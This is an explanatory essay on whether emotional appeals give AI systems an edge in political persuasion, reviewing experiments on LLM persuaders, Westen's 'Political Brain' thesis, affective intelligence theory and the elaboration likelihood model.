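# Emotional appeals, reasoned argument and the persuasive power of AI in politics

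## What would have to be true for emotion to give AI an edge over human persuaders?

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do about a political question by communicating with them. It includes speeches, campaign advertisements, debates, doorstep canvassing and now conversations with artificial intelligence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a campaign message in seconds or argue with a voter for as long as the voter keeps replying. Researchers have run large experiments to measure how much these systems shift political opinions and whether they do it better than people.

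One reason to expect that they would comes from an older idea about voters. According to Campaigns & Elections' *How Campaign Messages Are Received and Processed*, the psychologist Drew Westen concluded in the book *The Political Brain* that emotional messages have more impact than purely logical ones, mainly because of the way human brains work. Combine that idea with a machine that is good at stirring feelings, and an argument follows:

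1. Emotional appeals move people more than reasoned appeals do.
2. AI systems make better emotional appeals than people do.
3. Therefore AI systems out-persuade people in politics.

Most experiments on AI persuasion compare an AI system with human persuaders to see which changes more minds. A win for the AI would not show that emotional appeals work better than reasoned ones, or that AI is better than people at emotional appeals. If both kinds of appeal work equally well, the AI could still win by giving better arguments or more of them. If emotional appeals do work best but AI is no better at them than a practised canvasser, it could still win by adding facts that the canvasser does not know. Inferring from a win that emotion caused it is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

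There is already a result that makes the gap in the reasoning more than a technicality. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed more minds than elite competitive debaters did. They then held the AI to messages about as short and as slow as the debaters' own, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to zero. Speed and volume therefore account for much of the lead, however good or bad the AI is with feelings. (Short replies also leave less room for emotional language, so this result does not rule emotion out.)

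The premises do not quite guarantee the conclusion either. For it to follow, "better" has to mean more persuasive, since a more moving message can still change fewer minds. The AI also has to use emotional appeals when it tries to persuade. And human persuaders must not make up the difference in some other way, such as through the trust a neighbour has built up over years.

### Emotional and reasoned appeals

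An emotional appeal works mainly by arousing or invoking feelings about its subject, while a reasoned appeal works mainly by giving facts, evidence or arguments. Psychologists often call these affective and cognitive appeals. Ng, See and Cheung's *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* gives smiling faces and the word "optimism!" as examples of emotional material, and scientific diagrams and the phrase "give various benefits" as examples of reasoned material.

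Here is a case for raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, written both ways with the same figures:

- Reasoned: "At $7.25 an hour, a forty-hour week pays $290 before tax. At $15 it would pay $600. Congress should raise the minimum wage, because full-time work should cover the basic costs of living."
- Emotional: "Imagine working forty hours, coming home worn out, and having $290 before tax to show for it. Imagine the dread when the rent is due. At $15 an hour that week would pay $600, and you could breathe again. Congress should be ashamed. Raise the minimum wage."

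The two versions do not fully separate emotion from reasoned argument. The emotional version contains nearly the whole factual case. The reasoned version contains no words for feelings, but $290 for a week's work may well make a reader angry, and the last sentence relies on a sense of fairness. The emotional version is also longer and more like a story, so if it changed more minds, nobody could be sure that dread was the reason.

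Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, avoided this problem by making pairs of campaign advertisements with the same script but different music and images. The experiment took place during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts. An upbeat script ran either over neutral pictures with no music, or over warm pictures of children with uplifting music. A gloomy script ran either over the same neutral pictures, or over grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use with tense, discordant music. Any difference within a pair must therefore come from the music and images. The separation was still incomplete, because the tone of the scripts also affected what viewers felt. The design also doesn't test emotional language, which is what a text chatbot has to work with.

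Other researchers have handled the overlap differently. Ng and colleagues left out stories, metaphors and messages framed around gains or losses, reasoning that these can all change beliefs and feelings together. This makes the comparison cleaner but excludes some of the most common tools of political speech. In *Emotion and Reason in Political Language*, Gennaro and Ash (2022) scored six million speeches in the US Congress on a scale of emotionality instead of sorting them into two categories.

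Researchers also have to choose whether to define an emotional appeal by what its author intended, what the message contains, or what the audience felt. Brader went by intention. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argued for going by content. If researchers count only messages that frightened people as fear appeals, then finding that fear appeals persuade shows only that messages which frighten people also persuade them, and nobody learns how to write one. O'Keefe advised researchers to describe messages by their own features, and then test whether the audience's reported fear links the message to the outcome.

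A developer can instruct a model to be emotional, but the model may not write emotional text, and readers may not feel anything even if it does. If researchers record only the instruction, a weak result could mean either that emotion didn't persuade readers or that the text didn't make them feel any.

### Opinions, actions and conversations

A persuader may want to change an opinion, such as agreement with a $15 minimum wage, or to prompt an action, such as voting, donating or signing a petition. These goals differ because many people already agree with a cause but have done nothing about it. Political scientists use the term "mobilization" for getting such people to act.

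Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with British adults about one of eight real petitions, then recorded how much people supported the petition and whether they signed it with their name and email address. One of the experiments combined five models with three kinds of conversation, making 15 versions. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. So the premise that emotional appeals "move people more" contains two claims, that they change opinions more and that they lead more people to act, and either could be true without the other.

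Format also matters. A static message is a fixed text or video, whereas in a conversation each reply can respond to what the person has just written. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using the same models for both. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so some of the gain may come from the extra time and words rather than the back-and-forth. Much of the older evidence on emotional appeals, including Brader's, comes from static messages and may not apply to a chatbot that can respond to the particular worry a voter has just typed.

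### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups were alike on average in age, politics and everything else that might affect their answers. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people who talked with a persuader and the control group. The control group is needed because answers can drift between two ratings even when nobody is trying to change them, and a before-and-after comparison alone would count that drift as persuasion.

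Suppose the control group ends at an average of 50, a group that read a human's message ends at 55, and a group that read an AI's message ends at 58. The human's effect is 5 percentage points (55 − 50) and the AI's is 8 (58 − 50), a gap of 3 points. A writer could also accurately call the AI 60% more persuasive, since 8 is 60% more than 5, so it helps to check which figure a report is using.

The table splits the averages by type of message for two invented outcomes. In both, half of each group read an emotional message and half read a reasoned one.

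| Outcome | Persuader | After emotional message | After reasoned message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | 56 | 54 | 55 |
| A | AI | 62 | 54 | 58 |
| B | Human | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| B | AI | 55 | 61 | 58 |

In outcome A, both premises of the argument are true. Emotional messages beat reasoned ones, and the AI writes the best emotional messages. In outcome B, both premises are false, and the AI's whole lead comes from its reasoned messages. The last column shows the same 3-point gap for both outcomes, so that column alone can't distinguish them.

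Not every study uses a 0–100 average. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used a five-point scale, then sorted people into those who supported the policy and those who did not. A percentage point in its main results therefore means one person in a hundred becoming a supporter. This is not interchangeable with a point on a 0–100 average, because a small shift in one person's opinion barely changes the average but can count as a whole new supporter. Two of the experiments pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did not measure opinion change at all. They asked people how effective a message seemed, and people can admire a message without changing their opinion.

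To combine studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. They call the result *d*, or *g* when corrected for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example were 25 points, the AI's 3-point lead would be a *d* of 0.12. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In the 15-version petition experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05, almost no relationship.

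Estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. If the interval around the AI's 3-point lead ran from 1 to 5, the data would be hard to reconcile with no lead, but an interval from −1 to 7 would include zero, so the data would be compatible with no lead.

Ng and colleagues pooled 133 samples and found that emotional appeals had an average advantage of 0.105 over reasoned ones, with a confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.176. That interval reflects only uncertainty about the average, which is a poor guide to any particular message because results varied widely between studies. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect found by the next similar study is likely to fall, ran from −0.655 to 0.865. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, the average advantage for emotion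 is under 3 points, but the next study could plausibly find anything from a 16-point advantage for reason to a 22-point advantage for emotion.

### The human baseline

The claim that AI out-persuades "people" depends on which people. The human baseline is the set of human persuaders, or human-made messages, against which researchers compare an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on expert persuaders show how far the bar can move. Ordinary crowd workers, with no preparation, shifted opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Professional canvassers managed 6.9. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, managed 8.3, and 9.7 after coaching. An AI with the 8-point effect of the worked example would beat the crowd workers and the canvassers and fall just short of the debaters. (The real systems beat every group.)

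*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks under the same conditions. The typical adult is a sensible standard for measuring human-level ability in general. But a political campaign has options other than the typical adult, and a chatbot matters more to the campaign if it beats what the campaign already uses.

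Chen and colleagues used campaign-style video advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds as their human baseline. This comparison can help a campaign decide where to spend money, but it does not isolate the persuader's skill. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so some of their lead may come from the conversation format rather than the AI.

Their study also shows the danger of borrowing a baseline from another experiment. A technical fault replaced their video against a $15 minimum wage with a blank page, so they used an estimate from an earlier experiment, in which a similar advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for the make-up of their new participants reduced that estimate to 5.9 points. An AI that shifted opinion by 8 points would therefore seem less persuasive than the advertisement under the original estimate, but more persuasive under the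 adjusted one.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited debaters because debaters train to marshal large amounts of evidence quickly. Beating them is impressive, but it is weak evidence that AI makes better emotional appeals than people do, because debaters do not specialize in emotional appeals. A fairer test would pit the AI against people who are unusually good at stirring feelings, such as speechwriters, preachers or veteran fundraisers, with both sides making emotional appeals for the same policy in the same format.

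## Does emotion always beat reason in politics, as Westen claimed?

Westen, a clinical psychologist at Emory University, wrote *The Political Brain* (2007) to help Democrats win elections. The book mixes psychology with campaign advice and includes speeches that Westen wished Democratic candidates had given. The publisher summarizes its thesis as the claim that in politics, "when reason and emotion collide, emotion invariably wins." Westen's own explanations are often more careful. *If you want power, be emotional, not rational* (2007), Westen's article for the British magazine *The Spectator*, allows that an emotionally compelling argument is "not devoid of reason". On this account, voters do respond to facts, but only once something has made them care.

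### Westen's case

Much of Westen's argument rests on what he calls networks of association. These are bundles of ideas, images, memories and feelings that experience has linked, so that bringing one to mind stirs the others, often without the person noticing. Psychiatric News reported in *Even in an Election Year, Brains Are Bipartisan* that when Westen had an audience repeat the words "ocean, moon, and waves" and then name a laundry detergent, nearly everyone said Tide.

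Westen thinks political words work the same way. Cohen (2007), in *Counseling Democrats To Go For the Gut*, gave the example of the word "gun". It may remind city dwellers of murder and robbery, and rural voters of their father, deer hunting and gun rights. The phrase "gun control" makes a bad first impression on rural voters because "control" suggests a loss of freedom. Westen advised Democrats to talk about terrorists and criminals buying guns, which connects the same policy to a fear that rural voters share.

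Campaigns also build associations by telling stories. Cosgriff's *Review of The Political Brain by Drew Westen* describes how Ronald Reagan's "Morning in America" advertisement linked the president with families, weddings, picket fences and flags. If a candidate has no story, the opponent can supply one. When the "Swift Boat" advertisements of 2004 accused John Kerry of misrepresenting his war service, his slow response left the accusation unanswered for weeks and fitted the story Republicans were already telling, that he was weak.

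Democratic candidates have used both reasoned and emotional appeals. In a 2000 presidential debate, Al Gore warned that premiums under George W. Bush's Medicare plan would rise by 18 to 47 percent, and cited the actuaries who had calculated this. In Westen's rewrite, Gore says that rates would go up by about a third and ends with "That's not how we treat our parents and grandparents in this country." In a 1988 debate, Michael Dukakis was asked whether he would want the death penalty for the killer if his wife were raped and murdered. Parvin (2007) recounts in *Professor at the Polls* that Dukakis answered that there was no evidence that it deterred crime. Bill Clinton, whom Westen admires, usually opened with an emotional appeal, explained the problem and the solution, and closed with another emotional appeal.

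Clinton was also the only Democrat in the 40 years before the book to win the presidency twice. Yet *Drew Westen's 'Political Brain' gets Democratic candidates thinking* (Clark, 2007) reports that polls showed the average voter agreeing with Democrats on most policies. If people voted for the policies they preferred, Democrats should have done better. Westen's explanation is that voters ask first how they feel about a party and its principles, then about the candidate, and only last about the candidate's positions.

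### The brain-imaging study

The book begins with an experiment that Westen and four colleagues ran in the three months before the 2004 presidential election. For *Neural bases of motivated reasoning* (2006), they scanned the brains of 30 committed partisans, all men, who were judging contradictions in what politicians had said and done. Clark (2006) reported in Emory University's staff newspaper that each participant saw 18 sets of statements: six about Bush, six about Kerry and six about politically neutral men such as the actor Tom Hanks.

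Sightline, a think tank, reproduces one of the sets of Kerry statements, which the researchers had partly fictionalized. In a letter about the first Gulf War, Kerry thanks a constituent for opposing the war and mentions voting to give sanctions more time. Seven days later, he writes to another constituent that he has strongly supported the president's response from the start. Participants rated how far they agreed that the two statements contradicted each other, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then read a statement that explained away the contradiction, and gave a second rating.

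Partisans rated the opposing candidate's contradictions close to 4 and their own candidate's closer to 2. Democrats and Republicans did not differ in how they judged the neutral men. Psychologists call this partisan bias motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favors the conclusion a person wants. Westen's team describes it as the brain settling on a judgment that satisfies both the pressure to fit the evidence and the pressure to feel better.

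When participants faced a contradiction by their own candidate, several brain regions that earlier studies had linked with emotion, conflict and moral judgment were more active than when the contradiction came from a neutral man. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked with deliberate reasoning, showed no extra activity. Moments later, activity fell in regions linked with negative emotion and rose in part of the brain's reward system. Westen compared this reward to an addict's fix.

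These results don't show that the men "didn't even fire up the thinking parts of their brains," as a CBS columnist concluded. *Motivated Reasoning II* (2006), a post on the blog Mixing Memory, explains that the researchers subtracted the brain activity in one condition from the activity in another. If the reasoning regions are equally active when a man judges Kerry and when he judges Tom Hanks, the subtraction cancels out their activity and those regions appear dark in the picture. The reward finding is also less surprising than it sounds, because the same system responds to any small success, such as correctly identifying a chair.

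A bigger problem for the question of persuasion is that the study did not compare messages. It tested how committed partisans defend a view they already hold. They dismissed a factual contradiction, but they might have dismissed an emotional attack advertisement just as easily. Westen nevertheless based advice about advertising on the scans. According to Psychiatric News, he told psychoanalysts that an advertisement for universal health care would achieve little by giving the number of uninsured people, and much more by saying that everyone who works deserves to take their children to a doctor. He may well be right, but finding out would require showing the two advertisements to different people and comparing the results.

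### Three claims in one slogan

"Emotion invariably wins" could mean that feelings predict how people vote, that feelings bias how people reason, or that emotional messages persuade people more than reasoned ones do. Each could be true while the others are false, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Feelings clearly predict votes. In research on Bill Clinton's impeachment, Westen predicted people's judgments with 85 percent accuracy from their feelings alone. Adding what they knew about the case and the constitutional requirements improved the predictions by only three percent (Medical Xpress, 2008).

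Panagopoulos and Wang (2025), in *Rationality, affect, and vote choice*, found a similar pattern in surveys from the five US presidential elections between 2000 and 2016. They measured how much closer each voter felt to one party's ideology than to the other's, and how much more positively the voter felt about one candidate than about the other. A typical-sized difference (one standard deviation) in ideological closeness went with a 3.1-point higher chance of voting for the favored side, while a typical-sized difference in feelings went with a 9.2-point higher chance.

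But how a person feels about a candidate is very close to a preference for that candidate. Someone who settled on Barack Obama because of health policy will probably say in a survey that Obama makes them hopeful and proud. The two measures were also strongly correlated (from 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the election), so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Panagopoulos and Wang had to use a single seven-point ideology scale to represent the whole rational side of voting, and they acknowledged that voters' positions on specific issues might have captured it better.

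Even if feelings cause votes, those feelings may be a response to facts. Westen accepts this, and writes in *The Political Brain* that policies matter to the extent that they influence voters' emotions. Suppose a voter learns that full-time work at the federal minimum pays $290 a week, gets angry, and votes for the candidate who promises to raise the minimum wage. The anger would predict the vote, even though a fact persuaded the voter.

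The claim that feelings bias reasoning has good support, and not only from brain scans. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people a balanced set of arguments for and against affirmative action or gun control. People came away holding their existing views more strongly. The effect was greatest among those who felt most strongly and those who were most politically sophisticated. Westen's explanation is that knowing more about an issue makes it easier to build elaborate excuses for ignoring unwelcome evidence.

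Bias makes persuasion harder but not impossible. The Mixing Memory post points out that many Americans who had supported Bush and the Iraq War changed their minds as evidence against both piled up. When Westen's team asked people about the economy, he found "some connection to reality", although feelings about the party in power still far outweighed it. Elite debaters also changed minds in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

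The version of Westen's claim that matters for campaigns, and for arguments about AI persuasion, is that **emotional messages persuade more than reasoned ones**. Westen supports it mainly with campaign history, which is weak evidence because elections differ in so many ways. Gore, his prime example of a candidate who reasoned too much, won more votes nationwide than Bush in 2000. Reagan's "Morning in America" ad ran during a strong economic recovery, and its script cited jobs, interest rates and inflation alongside the weddings and flags.

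Hindsight makes the problem worse, because if winning is itself taken as a sign that a candidate connected with voters' emotions, no election could count against Westen's theory. That risk applies to Cosgriff's suggestion, made after the 2016 election, that the candidate who connected best had arguably won all three presidential elections since Westen's book came out.

### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the book in *What's the Matter with Westen?* (2008). Caplan's own book, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, had come out a month before Westen's. He agrees with Westen that most voters approach politics emotionally, but disputes almost everything Westen builds on that.

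One objection is that the brain science adds nothing to Westen's argument. Saying that Bush's words activated some region of the brain and so made people angry with Democrats explains no more than saying that the words made people angry with Democrats. This seems correct for campaign advice, since the participants' ratings show the bias without a brain scan. Westen could reply that the scans tested a different question, whether partisan bias engages the circuits people use for deliberate reasoning, which interests psychologists even if it is no use to a speechwriter.

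Caplan also disputes that Republicans are much better at emotional politics. Gore and Kerry were awkward candidates, but so were Gerald Ford and Bob Dole. The two parties had held roughly equal power since 1945, counting Congress, the states and the courts as well as the presidency. Caplan suspects availability bias, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *The Political Brain* itself warns readers about this bias. Polls give Westen a partial answer, because if voters preferred Democratic policies, Democrats should have held more than half the power. But other explanations fit just as well. Voters may care most about the few issues on which they side with Republicans, or may judge a government by the state of the economy.

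Caplan doubts that the speeches Westen wrote for Democrats would work outside a Democratic primary. In one, Gore responds to Bush's attacks with the words "coward", "drunk" and "disgrace". Westen has no good reply, because nobody had tested the speeches on voters, though doing so would have been fairly easy.

Caplan is most bothered that Westen, having shown how little voters care about evidence, wants only to help one side "build a better demagogue." Westen's defense is that an appeal can be both emotional and honest. In his book he advises candidates to tell the truth, and he told Cohen that unethical appeals subvert democracy. He also told Cohen that elections are contests between value systems rather than between plans. Caplan anticipated this argument about values, writing that even if nobody can reason about ultimate values, people can reason about how to achieve them. A voter who cares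 about low-paid workers still needs evidence to judge whether a $15 minimum wage would help them or put them out of work.

In the comments under the review, the economist Robin Hanson asked Caplan how much of his book he had devoted to reconsidering his own political beliefs. Caplan pointed to two chapters and an unpublished section.

### Can anxiety make people think harder?

Caplan treats emotion as something that stops voters from thinking. In 2000, the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen proposed that one emotion, anxiety, does nearly the reverse. Under their affective intelligence theory, people have two emotional systems for dealing with politics. When things are going as expected, enthusiasm keeps people to their habits, such as voting for their usual party. When something seems threatening or unfamiliar, anxiety interrupts those habits and makes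 people pay attention, look for information and reconsider.

For example, anxiety about a recession might lead a lifelong Democrat, who normally votes for the party without much thought, to read about both candidates' economic plans and give them more weight than the party label. If the theory is right, a frightening message could prepare someone to listen to a reasoned one, and it would make little sense to ask whether emotion or reason had won.

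Some studies fit the theory. Schoen's *Die Wirtschaftskrise, Angst und politische Urteilsbildung* (2010) examined the 2009 German federal election, held during a deep recession. Among people whom the crisis had made very anxious, party loyalty had less influence on the vote and attitudes to the issues had more. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Emotional Citizen* describes research in which fearful participants were more likely to choose the candidate they agreed with on the issues, while angry participants' choices were unrelated to whether they agreed with the candidate. Fear and anger are both negative emotions, so treating "emotion" as a single force would hide this difference.

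Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz challenged affective intelligence theory in 2008 by reanalysing the survey data behind it. Suppose that anxious Democrats are more likely than calm ones to vote Republican. The theory says that anxiety made them stop voting by habit and think again. Ladd and Lenz offered two simpler explanations, which Groenendyk (2016) sets out in *The anxious and ambivalent partisan*. Anxiety about a candidate may directly lower support for that candidate, without any extra thinking. Or people who have already turned against a candidate may then say that the candidate makes them anxious. Groenendyk adds a possibility from later research, that the survey questions about anxiety identify partisans who have mixed feelings about their own side.

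Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, defended the theory, arguing that Ladd and Lenz had taken too narrow a view of the evidence and that numerous experiments contradict their alternatives. Experiments have an advantage here because when researchers choose at random whom to make anxious, existing political preferences cannot have caused the anxiety.

Later evidence raises a different problem for affective intelligence theory. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search* (Funck and Lau, 2024) found that anxiety went with slightly more searching for information when people reported their own behavior, but the link disappeared when researchers measured the searching objectively. Anxious people may only think they are searching more. The meta-analysis also found little reliable evidence that emotions change whether voters rely on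 mental shortcuts or on evidence. So even if anxiety influences political judgment, as Brader argues, there isn't much sign that it makes voters more careful.

None of this shows that Westen was right. If people's preferences produce their feelings, as Ladd and Lenz suggested, then feelings would predict votes very well even without influencing them. The predictions in the impeachment research would still have been 85 percent accurate.

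### Damasio and the idea of a contest

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect decisions with feelings. These patients could do well on intelligence tests and still make ruinous choices about work, money and other people. Damasio argues that feelings carry the lessons of experience, so dread rules out a bad option before a person has finished listing its drawbacks. Without such feelings, people can reason about their options at length and still choose badly, because no option feels more important than another.

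This makes it harder to conclude from the imaging study that emotion beat reason. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was one of the regions that became more active when partisans defended their candidate. Damage to that region makes decisions worse, so activity there isn't by itself a sign that someone has stopped thinking sensibly.

Damasio's work also undermines the idea that reason and emotion collide. Westen cites Damasio's patients with approval and, in a passage that Daily Kos' *The Political Brain* quotes, concludes that "Every appeal is ultimately an emotional appeal", and that the only question is whether it is weak or strong. This is a reasonable position, but it makes the claim that emotion always wins trivial, because it leaves no unemotional appeals to beat. Damasio's work doesn't support the more interesting claim that messages written to stir feelings beat messages made of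 evidence, since people with healthy brains bring their own feelings to the evidence.

Westen's example of a good emotional appeal could also count as a reasoned one, depending on the definition. In 2007 Senator Jim Webb said that corporate chief executives made 20 times as much as the average worker when he graduated from college, and now made nearly 400 times as much. Westen counts this as emotional because it provokes outrage. O'Keefe's advice to classify messages by their content would make it a reasoned appeal, since it consists of two figures and a comparison. If the speech changed minds, it could therefore be cited as evidence for the power of either emotion or reason.

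Experiments comparing emotional and reasoned appeals don't support Westen's "invariably" either. Ng and colleagues calculated a prediction interval under which the next study could easily favor reason.

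## When do feelings persuade, and when do arguments?

Results that vary this much are an old problem in persuasion research. By the late 1970s, psychologists had found that almost any feature of a message could make it more persuasive in one experiment, less persuasive in another and have no effect in a third. Even crediting a message to an expert sometimes made it less persuasive. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that these effects depend largely on how hard the audience is thinking. Their theory, the elaboration likelihood model, has shaped much of the later research on feelings and arguments.

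### Two routes to persuasion

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean thinking carefully about information relevant to an issue. Suppose the US Treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. A voter who reworks last year's tax return under the new rules and lists the plan's pros and cons is elaborating a great deal. Another voter, who supports the plan because the secretary seems trustworthy, is hardly elaborating at all.

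How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects them personally, and among people who enjoy thinking. Ability depends on whether they know enough about the subject, can follow the message, and are free from distractions.

When people have both the motivation and the ability to think about a message, persuasion follows what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They weigh the arguments, and the result depends on whether the thoughts that come to mind are mostly favorable. Strong arguments win them over, while weak ones may put them off. When motivation or ability is missing, persuasion follows the peripheral route. People then rely on a cue, such as an expert's endorsement or pleasant music, that sways them without their having to judge the arguments. Most real cases fall between these two extremes.

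People who take the central route can still be biased. A committed partisan may think hard about an argument to find fault with it, as the politically sophisticated people in Taber and Lodge's experiments probably did.

The model also predicts that opinions formed by careful thought last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and do more to guide behavior. According to the model, judging each argument leads people to recall what they already know about the issue, which connects the new opinion to that knowledge. A voter who merely liked the music in a campaign advertisement doesn't make this connection, so the effect may fade unless the campaign keeps running the advertisement until election day.

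### The comprehensive-exam experiment

The classic test of the two routes is an experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) describe in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They had 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listen to a recorded speech, supposedly to rate its quality for campus radio. The speaker argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

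- Involvement: half the students read that the university was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them. The other half read that any changes would come in ten years.
- Argument strength: the strong speech used statistics and other evidence, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had adopted the exam. The weak speech relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job.
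- Source expertise: students learned that the speech drew on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school.

The table gives the average attitude toward the exam in each group. Zero is about the middle of the whole sample, and higher numbers mean more support.

| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
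|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised average support by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, while a speaker's expertise raised it by only about 0.1. Among students who would have left long before the exam began, expertise raised support by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. A separate group that heard no speech averaged −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam starting the next year were reliably more favorable than the group that heard no speech.

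This supports the idea of two routes but does not compare reason with emotion, because neither speech was an emotional appeal and the peripheral cue was a set of credentials.

It is also unclear what made the strong arguments strong. Petty and colleagues chose arguments that had produced mostly favorable thoughts in an earlier group of students. That is a sensible way to set up the experiment, but like defining fear appeals by whether they frighten people, it doesn't show how to write a strong argument. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) found that materials of this kind mix an argument's strength with its valence, meaning how good or bad the things it describes are. "The exam will raise your salary" might therefore count as a strong argument partly because students want more money.

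### Two other accounts

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. It distinguishes systematic processing, which means weighing a message's content, from heuristic processing, which means applying a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". The two can happen together, so a voter may study a candidate's housing plan and also be reassured by an endorsement.

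In one experiment in Chaiken (1980), people with a personal stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, however likable the speaker was. People with little at stake were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them. To rule this out, they used two speeches of equal length, each with eight arguments.

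Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed that persuasion has only one route and that a cue is just another piece of evidence. "The Carnegie Commission knows about education, and it supports the exam" leads to a conclusion in the same way that "test scores rose elsewhere" does. Evidence differs instead in how hard it is to take in. If they are right, a long and complicated résumé should sway mainly people who are willing to work through it, while a simple one-line argument could sway almost anyone. None of the three theories predicts that emotional messages are generally more persuasive.

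### Peripheral does not mean emotional

The distinction between the central and peripheral routes to persuasion differs from the one between reasoned and emotional appeals. Credentials can work as a peripheral cue without stirring any feelings, and Petty and Cacioppo accept that feelings can be central to judging an issue on its merits. *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015) describes five ways an emotion can affect persuasion, depending mostly on how much people are thinking and when the emotion arises.

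A feeling can persuade by acting as a cue. A voter half-watching an advertisement may feel cheered by the music and like the candidate a little more as a result. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment in which people saw an advertisement for a pen during either a funny or a neutral television program. Those who saw it during the funny program liked the pen more. When they had little reason to think about pens, their good mood seemed to directly improve their opinion of the pen.

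**As an argument.** People who are thinking carefully may treat a feeling as evidence if it seems relevant. A voter who is frightened by the thought of a candidate controlling nuclear weapons might count that fear against the candidate. An advertisement about flooding can make fear a reason to vote for new flood defenses. But fear appeals tend to work only if people believe both that the threat is serious and that the proposed action would prevent it, so voters who think the defenses would fail may be frightened and still vote no.

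Emotions can also persuade by biasing thought. In another experiment, researchers made people sad or angry, then warned them that failing to adopt a policy would have either saddening or angering consequences. The warnings persuaded more when they matched the mood, because the consequences then seemed more likely. For example, a voter who is angry about a corruption scandal may find it easier to believe that politicians will keep enriching themselves without a new ethics law. The effect appeared only among people high in "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is to think carefully, because thinking harder gave the emotion more chance to influence them.

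Feelings can affect persuasion by changing how much people think about a message. Happy people often examine a message less closely than sad people do. After a victory rally, a cheerful supporter might accept a weak argument that a sadder one would question. But happy people can be the more careful readers when a message is uplifting, and anger has increased scrutiny in some experiments and reduced it in others. Affective intelligence theory holds that anxiety also affects how much people think.

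Feelings can affect persuasion by changing how much people trust their own thoughts. Briñol and colleagues had students read either a strong or a weak case for making them carry identification cards on campus, then recall a time when they had been happy or sad. The happy students were more persuaded than the sad ones by the strong case, but less persuaded by the weak one. Happiness made them trust whatever they had already thought, including their objections. A rousing end to a political speech could therefore help a candidate with a good case but hurt one with a bad case.

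The same emotion can therefore have different effects at different points in a message. Bill Clinton habitually opened and closed with an emotional appeal, which may have changed how people listened at the start and made them surer of their reactions at the end. A chatbot told only to "be emotional" could produce any of these effects, some of which would make it less persuasive.

### Matching the appeal to the attitude

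The basis of someone's existing opinion may matter too. Suppose two voters oppose nuclear power, one because they dread meltdowns and the other because they think new reactors cost too much. According to the theory of affect–cognition matching, an emotional appeal should work better on the first voter and a reasoned appeal on the second. A supporter of nuclear power might tell the first about a family who feel safe living beside a reactor, and show the second cost estimates.

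Leandre Fabrigar and Petty reported evidence for matching in 1999, but earlier research had been contradictory. In 1990, Murray and Karen Millar found that arguments worked better when they did *not* match the basis of the attitude. They suggested that a matching argument directly challenges the way a person has chosen to think about something, which provokes counterarguments. On this view, the voter who dreads meltdowns has counterarguments ready for soothing stories but may have none for cost estimates.

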